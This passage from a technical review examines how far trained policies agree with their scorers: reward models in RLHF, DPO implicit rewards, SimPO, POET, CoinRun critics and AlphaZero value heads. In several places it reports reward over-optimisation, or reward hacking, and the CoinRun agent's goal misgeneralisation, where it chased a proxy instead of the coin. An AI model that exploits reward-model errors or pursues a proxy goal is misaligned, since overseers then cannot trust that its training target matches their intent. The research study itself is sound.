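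Lu and colleagues had their best and fifth-best policies answer the same 1,000 instructions. Human annotators chose between the two answers to each instruction without knowing which policy wrote which. The best reward model also scored both answers, and its preference differed from the annotators' on about 40% of pairs according to the main text, or 35% according to the abstract. The comparison did not use the policies' own probabilities.

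Human labellers disagree too, as InstructGPT's did on about 27% of comparisons, so some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the mismatch is the reward model's error. But the same reward model did well on answers from the existing datasets, which suggests that the policies' answers were harder for it to judge. RLHF also worked significantly better after Lu and colleagues removed the instructions that caused mismatches.

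They then built an automatic score, SEAM, to find such instructions without annotators. For each instruction it adds up, over a set of bad answers r*,

(policy's probability of r*) × max(R(r*) − R(r), 0),

where R is the reward model's score and r is a known good answer. The second factor is positive only when the reward model scores the bad answer higher. The bad answers come from one of three sources: good answers to related but different questions, deliberately poor answers by GPT-4, or text altered by an adversarial attack to fool the reward model. In the implementation, the probability is adjusted for length.

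SEAM combines a policy's likelihoods with a reward model's errors, which makes it closer to a measure of risk than of disagreement. A policy that ranked every answer as its reward model did would still get a bad SEAM score if both favoured the same poor answers. SEAM also uses the policy from before reinforcement learning. Filtering training data with SEAM improved RLHF performance by 4.5%.

A newer experiment found much better agreement between reward and correctness. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a language model as the judge, and checked each of the 25,600 answers in a run against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge scored the correct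 one higher 95.6% of the time. Some of that may come from telling easy questions from hard ones, since the two answers in a pair could be to different questions. The task's answers could also be checked, unlike the answers to many Stack Exchange questions.

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that scores on it and on other benchmarks had a low correlation with the quality of policies trained by PPO. The policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies creative writing, treats agreement on human-written stories and agreement on a changing policy's stories as separate measurements. It rates whole policies by the preferences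 of two evaluators, and warns that similar ratings do not imply agreement about individual responses.

### Policy and reward model side by side

The direct test would be to sample several answers to each prompt from a trained policy, then correlate the policy's log-probabilities for those answers with the scores from the reward model used to train it. This would take little compute for anyone with both models. Few published measurements resemble this test, and the ones below all differ from it in some important way.

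The closest measurement for DPO comes from Meng and colleagues, who worked with Mistral and Llama 3 models. After DPO training, the average log-likelihood ranked only about half of the training pairs in the same order as the implicit reward, as would be expected if the two orders were unrelated. The disagreement comes from the reference model and from dividing by length, not from failed optimisation. Their method, SimPO, removes it by definition, since its reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by a constant. However, the pairs were training data, not fresh samples from the finished policy.

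*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest measurement for RLHF with a separate reward model. It used three matched 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2: the model before RLHF, the reward model, and the policy trained with it. The policy generated 50,000 texts, two for each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 sampling settings. Across these texts, reward and log-probability had a rank correlation of 0.38.

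That log-probability came from the model before RLHF, so 0.38 measures the reward model's agreement with the policy's starting point. If training had reached the optimum, the trained policy's log-probabilities would also reflect the reward, so the correlation among answers to a single prompt would be higher. The 0.38 also combines answers to different prompts. A reward model's scores are only comparable within a prompt, so the combined figure could be higher or lower than a typical correlation within one prompt.

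Tan and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they compared averages over large collections of texts. There the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. They explain this with the formula for the best policy:

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

In a large sample of texts from π*, the average of the left-hand side is close to a fixed number. The averages of the two varying terms on the right must then add up to roughly a constant, so a sample with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the earlier model. This constraint doesn't apply to individual texts, and among them reward and log-probability can be positively correlated. Such a reversal between individuals and groups is known as Simpson's paradox.

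The correlation of −0.93 mostly reflects differences between 25 sampling settings. Tan and colleagues computed it from 50,000 collections, each made by drawing 200,000 texts, with repeats, from the 2,000 written under one setting. With so many draws, collections from the same setting have nearly identical averages. Answers sampled at higher temperatures, which make a model's word choices more random, were less probable and scored higher. The correlation therefore does not show that the policy ranked its own answers in the opposite order to its reward model.

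Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, designed two measures of conflict between a policy and a reward model. The first, PACS, applies to a single answer. It takes the reward and the log-probability, expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for that prompt, and reports the absolute difference. The second covers all the sampled answers to a prompt. Liu and colleagues call it the Kendall-Tau distance, but it is really a correlation:

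K-T = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A K-T value of 1 means the policy and the reward model rank the answers identically, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs on which they agree is (1 + K-T) / 2. Both measures use total log-probability, so differences in answer length can show up as conflict.

Liu and colleagues used these measures to decide where to ask for more feedback. They deliberately paired a policy and a reward model with different gaps in their training. For the safety task, they fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on seven categories of harm and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on eight, with only one category in common. They sampled eight answers per prompt, collected extra labels where the conflict was greatest, retrained the reward model and then ran PPO.

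Their published results compare the trained policies with a stronger "gold" reward model used for evaluation, not with the reward model that trained them. After ordinary PPO, K-T was 0.27 on the helpfulness task (agreement on about 64% of pairs) and 0.042 on the safety task (about 52%). With the extra feedback, K-T on helpfulness reached as much as 0.67 (84% of pairs). Feedback on the same number of randomly chosen answers gave at most 0.49, so some of the gain came from having more labels.

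The safety figures are hard to interpret because the gold model for that task gives lower scores to safer answers. If Liu and colleagues did not reverse those scores, a positive K-T would mean that the policy favoured the less safe answers.

The two measures also sometimes contradict each other. Ordinary PPO on the helpfulness task has an average PACS of 1.85. For two standardised scores with correlation ρ, the average difference cannot exceed √(2(1 − ρ)), so a value of 1.85 requires a correlation of about −0.7 or lower, yet the K-T for the same model is positive. In one of the safety runs, PACS is 0.0003, which should mean almost perfect agreement, while K-T is 0.0019, which means none. A policy that wrote nearly the same answer every time could produce both numbers, since there would be no order left to compare, but that would not explain the helpfulness result. The experiment is better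 evidence for using conflict to choose what to label than for any particular rate of disagreement.

Most work on more recent reward models has not examined the policies trained on them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and found that they reward or penalise text for resembling the style of particular language models. This finding relates reward scores to the likelihood of text under language models, but those language models were not trained on the reward models tested.

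Fein and colleagues also found that length affects different reward models in opposite ways. They took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a model pad them from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the padded versions higher than the originals, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below wrong answers. Shorter texts nearly always have a higher total likelihood, so the same policy's ranking could appear to match one of these reward models and differ from another because of length alone.

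## Training experiments with direct preference optimization

DPO gives the cleanest test of whether a policy ranks responses as its scorer does, because the same network fills both roles. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if training shifts the odds towards the preferred response. If the reference model gave the other response a higher probability, the policy's own ranking changes only when that shift is large enough to reverse the order.

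### Pairs that training corrected

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using three random seeds for each model. They applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to every model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five passes through the data and Llama 2 for one. They then checked on 1,000 of the training pairs whether the reference model and the current policy gave the preferred response the higher total likelihood.

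DPO steadily lowered the loss and widened the gap in implicit reward, even on pairs that the policy continued to rank wrongly. The only exceptions were pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly and the policy came to rank wrongly. In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, the loss on held-out pairs was lowest after the first pass, when a developer would normally stop training. By then, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped to the correct order. This figure comes from one Pythia run, but Chen and colleagues say they reproduced their main results across all three models and all seeds.

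Released models misrank slightly more than half of the pairs in this dataset by total likelihood. If the same was true of Pythia, the corrections added at most about five percentage points to its ranking accuracy, before subtracting the pairs that training made worse.

Poor generalisation cannot explain the result, because the policy was trained on these same pairs. Early stopping explains part of it. Each pair has only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the policy raises the odds of the preferred response, and a policy that memorised the dataset would eventually rank every pair correctly. In the experiment, ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until long after the held-out loss had started to rise.

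### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the exact loss at which a pair changes order. Let c be the reference model's lead for the worse response, in nats, and let m be the policy's current lead for the better one. The DPO loss on the pair is then

−log σ(β(m + c)).

At the start of training, m equals −c, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. The policy ranks the pair correctly once m reaches zero, when the loss is −log σ(βc). A policy therefore ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc).

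Suppose the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the better one, and β is 0.1. The loss on this pair has to fall from 0.693 to about 0.127 before the policy gives the two responses equal probability. At a loss of 0.2, the implicit reward of the better response is 1.5 points higher, which predicts that 82% of raters would prefer it. But training has shifted the log-odds by only 15.1 of the 20 nats needed, so the policy still gives the worse response about 137 times the probability of the better one.

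The table gives the threshold for other leads at β = 0.1. The last column uses the formula for the size of DPO's updates, which shrink as the implicit reward improves.

| Reference model's lead for the worse response | Loss at which the order flips | Size of update at that point, relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 95% |
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 76% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 54% |
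| 20 nats | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 1.3% |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.009% |

A lead of 50 nats is common between texts that differ in length by a few dozen tokens. For such a pair, the updates almost vanish before the policy changes its ranking. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction" and proposes a variant called HyPO, which identifies the affected pairs using a smoothed measure of the reference model's lead.

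Theorem 4.1 rearranges the loss, so it holds for any network, but it does not prove that training must stop short of the threshold. The threshold also depends on β. Flipping the order of the 20-nat pair requires the policy to shift the odds by 20 nats at any β, but a smaller β makes each nat count for less in the loss. At β = 0.01, the order flips at a loss of 0.598, which can give the misleading impression that the flip is much easier to reach.

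Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a fixed target instead of shrinking updates. It trains the policy until its log-odds for the better response exceed the reference model's by 1/(2τ), where τ is chosen in advance. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model's log-odds favored the worse response by more than the target.

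The measurements fit the theorem's emphasis on the reference model. At the lowest held-out loss, most of the pairs that a policy ranked correctly were ones its reference model had already ranked correctly. For these pairs, any loss below 0.693 is enough for the policy to rank them correctly.

The most extreme pairs fail for a different reason. Their loss stays above 0.693 after training, as it did for the VPN pair, so the implicit reward itself usually ranks the rejected reply higher. The reference model's lead was 423.4 nats on a question about bath toys and 418.7 on one about brainwashing, and the loss averaged 2.2 and 0.95 respectively over three seeds. Chen and colleagues note that hard pairs tend to be long and that easy pairs tend to have less ambiguous labels. The preferred reply about bath toys, for example, is a list of around twenty items that breaks off mid-sentence.

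The implicit reward can also be wrong when the reference model has no preference among responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which a policy with only one adjustable number, θ, chooses among three responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The published averages fit true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is best.

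With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the probability of the best response to 48% and the average reward to 1.17. With a different mix of comparisons, it lowered that probability to 21% and the average reward to 0.895, below the 1.0 that random choice would give. Because the reference model is uniform, the implicit reward and the policy's likelihoods rank the responses in the same order in both cases, and in the second case that order is wrong. The policy could not represent the true order of all three responses, so its errors depended on which pairs appeared most often.

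### Preferred responses that lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". The paper found severe cases even with one prompt and single-token responses.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of the effect to the shape of the logarithm. In its example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response a probability of 0.1. The log-probability of the preferred response can rise by at most about 0.9 nats, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while that of the rejected response can fall without limit. Most of the available improvement in the loss therefore comes from making the rejected response less likely.

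For example, suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.005. The log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise by 2.3 nats, so the loss falls, but the policy now writes the preferred response half as often. All other responses together go from 50% of its output to 79.5%.

The scorer's ranking changes too. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward is now −0.07 for the preferred response and −0.30 for the rejected one. Probabilities sum to one, so some other responses must have become more likely. Those responses have positive implicit rewards, so the scorer ranks them above the response the rater chose, although no rater compared them with it. Whether this does harm depends on what those responses are, and *Unintentional Unalignment* notes that displacement is not always a problem.

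A DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, but both depend on the same weights. If the two responses are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower that of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes this similarity as an important cause of the drop in the preferred response's probability, which it also observes on test data. Similar pairs are common in preference datasets such as UltraFeedback because both responses answer the same prompt.

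*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a more general condition. One DPO step raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the policy's implicit reward predicts. A preferred response can therefore become less likely if the implicit reward overestimates its chance of winning.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

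Chen and colleagues point out that a policy could reach high ranking accuracy by learning to classify existing responses well while still writing poor ones itself. To test how ranking accuracy relates to the quality of a policy's own text, they had GPT-4 compare Pythia 2.8B's answers with the reference model's on 500 training prompts at successive points in DPO training.

Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The win rate began to fall before the usual stopping point, while the loss on test pairs was still decreasing, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

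A second experiment multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. Setting the constant to 0 removes the reference model, so every pair flips at a loss of 0.693, and larger values make wrongly ranked pairs harder to flip. With the constant at 1.25 or above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With a weaker reference term, the policy's weights moved further from their starting values, and the two measures no longer moved together.

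Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the gap between the two responses in fixed pairs eventually damages writing skills the model acquired in pretraining. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the case for treating uncorrected pairs as a defect, because a developer who kept training until most of them flipped would probably get a worse policy. The evidence comes from one model size and one dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

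### Using the likelihood as the reward

Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO, the average log-likelihood was higher for the preferred response in only about half of their training pairs. By contrast, they treated this mismatch as something to remove.

Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and makes the reward β times the average log-probability per token. The loss is

−log σ(β · avg(chosen) − β · avg(rejected) − γ),

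where γ is a target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the other's. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the average for the chosen response has to be half a nat per token higher to reach the target.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for its preference for long answers. SimPO beat DPO on this measure with all four starting models, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Removing one component at a time from the Mistral runs gave the following length-controlled win rates.

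| Training method | Mistral, base model | Mistral, instruction-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without averaging over length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

If SimPO worked mainly because its reward matches the likelihood, it should keep most of its advantage without the margin. It does with the instruction-tuned model, keeping 4.1 of the 5.3 points, but with the base model it keeps only 1.7 of 6.4.

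The last row is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Without averaging, the reward is the total log-likelihood, so it ranks responses exactly as the policy's sampling probabilities do. Yet the policy did worse than under DPO, producing long and repetitive text. Preferred responses are often longer, and a policy can rank a longer text first by total likelihood only if it inflates the probability of long text in general.

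SimPO's reward accuracy is the same as its per-token ranking accuracy. Raising the target margin kept increasing this accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues saw the same divergence with a different method, model and dataset, so it is less likely to be specific to either experiment.

### What happens without a reference model

SimPO has no penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Meng and colleagues saw little drift in practice, which they credited to small learning rates and varied data. They warned, however, that the method could in principle lead to reward hacking.

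Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested a closely related objective under reinforcement learning. They show that the core of SimPO follows from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probability. If α sets the size of that bonus, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with the reference model's probability removed. A perfectly trained policy would therefore rank every pair of responses as its reward model does, for any α. SimPO's length averaging and target margin do not follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions.

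The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts with a separate reward model and fresh samples from the policy. At a learning rate of 10^−6, where training with a KL penalty was stable, every model trained with the entropy bonus over-optimised its reward. At 10^−7, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at 5 × 10^−8.

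The entropy bonus did not account for the stability of the successful runs. The smallest model did about as well at the lower learning rate with the bonus set to zero. In the failed runs, the bonus grew as training went wrong. Çağatan and Akgün explain that as a policy drifts, the KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus increases whenever the policy generates text to which it assigns low probability. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

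Çağatan and Akgün's experiment shows that an objective whose optimum ranks responses perfectly can produce a bad policy in practice, because nothing limits how far the policy exploits errors in the reward model. It does not show that SimPO itself is unstable, because SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy. The experiment used one seed per setting and one task, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model could be chance.

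They attribute SimPO's success to its fixed margin, which they say serves much of the same function as the reference model. During DPO training on Pythia 1B, the reference model's log-odds between chosen and rejected responses stayed in a narrow range, which a constant could approximate. But these were averages over batches, which hide differences between pairs. In some pairs in Chen and colleagues' data, one response led the other by more than 400 nats.

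### Early tokens and unequal lengths

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first few tokens of an answer, which affect everything the model writes after them and are where it is least certain. DPO and SimPO give every token in a response equal weight, so the first ten tokens of a 300-token answer contribute little to its score. Training can therefore widen the gap in score between two complete responses while hardly changing the model's preference between their openings.

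To see which part of a response determines its quality, Xiao and colleagues cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had two language models complete the fragments, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the preferred response's opening scored higher than completions of the other response's opening, even when the cut came very early. The gap grew as the fragments got longer, but by less and less.

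POET cuts both responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. Comparing equal-length openings provably leads to the same best policy as comparing whole responses, provided that the comparison includes the expected value of the best continuation. POET leaves out that value, which nobody can compute, and keeps the preference label given to the full responses. According to a reward model, the shortened responses had the same order of quality as the full ones in 91% to 99% of pairs, depending on the data.

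The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.8 points, for DPO on a Mistral base model. The other results were more mixed.

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | With POET | Raw win rate, DPO | With POET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, base | 12.9% | 24.7% | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3, base | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 65.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
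| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 78.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 72.2% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to shorter answers, which the judge tends to score lower. However, the instruction-tuned Llama 3's score also dropped from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. In another test, which used SimPO and pairs that differed less in quality, POET lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points.

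DPO's improvement may come more from equal response lengths than from the emphasis on early tokens. Xiao and colleagues also tried SamPO, which removes the effect of length by computing the reward from tokens sampled at random from the whole response. It raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, close to POET's 24.7%. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1%.

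Theorem 4.1 suggests why length matters so much. A reference model's largest leads come from differences in length. Cutting both responses to the same length removes that part of the lead, so a much smaller shift is enough to reverse their order. Early tokens may matter more for SimPO, which already averages over length. With SimPO, POET added 4.2 points, while SamPO gave no improvement.

The early-token account also fits the safety results, because refusing and complying usually differ in the first few words. After DPO on pairs labelled for safety, Mistral responded safely to 45.2% of 500 harmful requests, and POET raised this to 82.1%. Xiao and colleagues warn that POET may not be suitable for mathematics problems, where the last line may decide whether an answer is right.

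### Recognising a cycle without producing one

In the experiments above, the policy could write the preferred responses but often gave others a higher probability. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a task involving Hamiltonian cycles, for which the policy could hardly write any correct responses. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP.

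Each prompt described a network of ten points. The network started as a random cycle, which guaranteed a solution, and each of the other possible links was added with a probability of 20%. Both responses listed all ten points in some order, but only the chosen response's order formed a cycle. There were 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples.

They trained Pythia-1B on these pairs with the DPO loss for 15 passes, using β = 0.01. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model from the same starting network on the same pairs. The DPO model's implicit reward and the reward model both ranked every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, averaged over three seeds, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the reward model 98.0%.

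They then had the DPO-trained model write one answer for every network in both sets, sampling at a temperature of 1. It produced no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on. Results were similar with larger and smaller networks, different link densities and other values of β.

With one sample for each of 1,200 networks, the experiment could easily miss a small improvement. A random ordering of ten points traces any particular cycle about once in 181,000 tries, so training could have made correct answers ten times as likely without producing one in the test. The result still rules out the idea that a model must learn to write correct answers before its implicit reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones.

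Razin and colleagues prove that a model does not have to be good at generating correct answers for its implicit reward to distinguish them from incorrect ones. The implicit reward measures how much training changed a response's probability, so a model can separate the two by making every correct answer more likely by the same factor. To score correct answers δ points above all incorrect ones, the model needs to raise the total probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

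Suppose the reference model has a one in 10 million chance of answering correctly, β is 0.1, and every correct answer has an implicit reward one point higher than every incorrect one. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so the trained model answers correctly about 0.2% of the time. Even though the implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, a user would need around 450 samples on average to get one correct answer.

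The guarantee is much weaker at the experiment's β of 0.01, where a one-point margin corresponds to a factor of about 10^43. A margin over every possible wrong answer also raises the odds of a correct answer by at least that factor, because the implicit reward is calculated from the policy's probabilities. If Pythia's margins were anywhere near one point, it could still have failed to write a single cycle for either of two reasons. Its initial chance of writing a valid answer in an unfamiliar format may have been extremely small. Alternatively, its implicit reward may have been reliable only for wrong answers like those in the dataset, and may have scored other wrong answers as highly as correct ones. The reported accuracy is consistent with both explanations, since the test pairs had the same form as the training pairs.

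### Implicit rewards and exact wording

On ordinary text, implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than separate reward models, even with the same starting network, data and loss. Razin and colleagues argue that this is because implicit rewards depend more on particular tokens. Some researchers had attributed the gap to using one model to both score and write text, but the cycle experiment is evidence against that explanation.

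A separate reward model scores a response using an internal representation of the whole response. Training on one pair raises the score of a new response if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Two sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so their scores tend to rise together.

An implicit reward is calculated from token probabilities, which sum to one at each position. If training makes "yes" more likely at some position, it must make other tokens, including "certainly", less likely. An answer's implicit reward can therefore fall because the preferred answer in training had the same meaning but different wording.

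Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for one-token answers, assuming that internal representations stay fixed. The loss uses the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, which depends only on those tokens' output weights, so training never changes the weights of tokens outside the dataset. Any two unseen tokens therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy in ranking them stays at 50%. A separate reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations are well organised.

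In a test with longer answers, four language models learned to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Preferred training answers included "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected ones included "My judgement: no". Separate reward models and implicit rewards both scored 100% on the original wordings. On new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope", the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%.

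A score of 2% means that the implicit rewards reversed the order almost every time, which unfamiliar words alone would not explain. The choice of wordings may have contributed, because the new agreeing answers begin with "My", as did half of the rejected answers in training. A scorer that relied on tokens would have learned to give such answers lower rewards. The test demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but because it used only a handful of phrases, it is weak evidence of how often the mechanism reverses rankings in normal use.

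Razin and colleagues also trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on chat data from UltraFeedback or on mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Same dataset | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
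| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The weakness of implicit rewards therefore appears only when the wording changes. Models trained on chat did better with implicit rewards when the subject changed to mathematics and code, and the dependence on tokens does not explain this. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap, so the offset that separates DPO's two rankings does not explain its scorer's lower accuracy.

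## Actors and critics in games and simulated control

Comparing a policy with its scorer is easier in a game or a simulated robot than in a language model. A game usually offers only a few moves at a time, so researchers can examine every option, and for some games they know the true value of every position. The scorer in these systems is usually a critic or value head. The conflicts researchers have found between policies and critics have several causes, and more training removes only some of them.

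### CoinRun and the end wall

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills in the new setting but appeared to pursue something other than the reward.

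The policy and the critic used the same convolutional network to process the image, and each had its own network on top. To find out what the critic responded to, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The averages were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

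In levels built with an end wall that the agent could walk through, the critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell once it had passed. The agent still kept moving right, and it passed through the wall all 114 times it reached one. A policy that preferred the states with the highest estimated values would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

Langosco and colleagues describe what the policy learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic had learned to treat the wall as a sign of the coin, and the policy had learned to move right, which always led to the wall. Both shortcuts worked on every training level.

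### What the wall test compares

V only forecasts reward. Its high value at the end wall was correct on the training levels, where an agent there was about to collect 10 points. If the coin is somewhere else, the forecast is wrong, and waiting at the wall earns nothing.

The critic still implies a ranking of actions. Stepping through the wall and standing still both earn no points, but stepping through leads to a state with a lower V. By that one-step comparison, the policy chose the worse action. But a trained PPO policy does not make this comparison when it acts. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that the value network in an actor-critic system has no effect on the policy after training. The comparison could not arise during training either, because touching the coin ended the level.

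If training had continued on levels with permeable walls, the actor and critic would probably have moved closer together. A step past the wall would have had a negative advantage at first, so PPO would have made it less likely. Meanwhile, the critic would have learned that reaching the wall brings no reward, so its value peak there would have shrunk. The experiment shows that two functions trained together can generalise differently even when they share most of their network. On ordinary levels the two didn't conflict, since both favoured going right.

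The phrase about proxies also makes the policy sound more dependent on the critic than it was. PPO's updates combine the critic's estimates with rewards from the game, so the policy also learned from collecting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found that the policy was much less likely to ignore the coin when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is not guaranteed to prevent this problem when such levels are too rare. If running right earns full reward on 98% of levels and nothing on the rest, a policy that always runs right is within 2% of the best possible score, and training may stop there. Both results are about whether the policy pursues the coin, and it could learn to do so while its critic still responded to the wall.

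Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a policy's choices in unfamiliar settings follow a single ranking. They used PPO to train 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object one score, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

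These policies mostly followed a consistent order, even for objects absent from training. The order also depended on training history, because agents still favoured features of their first goal after a second stage that rewarded a different goal. These scores describe the policies' choices. Reading the critics' values in the same mazes would show whether they give the same order, a much broader test than a single wall.

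### AlphaZero on solved games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a network with two outputs. For each board position, the policy head gives every legal move a probability, and the value head predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations, favouring moves with high policy probabilities and moves that lead to positions with high predicted values. AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

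According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, AlphaZero plays almost randomly when its value head is replaced with a random function, but becomes only somewhat weaker when its policy head is replaced with equal probabilities. The value head therefore has a much larger role in AlphaZero than the critic has in CoinRun.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for contradictions between the two heads. AlphaZero's loss for a position is

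(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

where z is the game's result, v the value head's prediction, π(a) the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) the policy head's probability for that move. The first term trains the value head to predict results and the second trains the policy head to imitate the search. No term requires the two heads to agree with each other.

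Tic-tac-toe has few enough legal positions to check them all. AlphaZero soon learned to play it optimally, but its value head made some large errors, mostly on positions AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions the policy chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

Grupen and colleagues say that such contradictions are frequent in practice, though the most extreme value errors seem infrequent from their figures. On about 4% of tic-tac-toe positions, the value head had a squared error above 3, which means it confidently predicted the wrong winner. They also note that search hides the problem, since AlphaZero can play perfectly without ever reaching the positions it misjudges.

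To measure misalignment, they turn the value head into a second policy by looking one move ahead:

π_v(a) = exp(v(position after a)) / Σ exp(v(position after b)),

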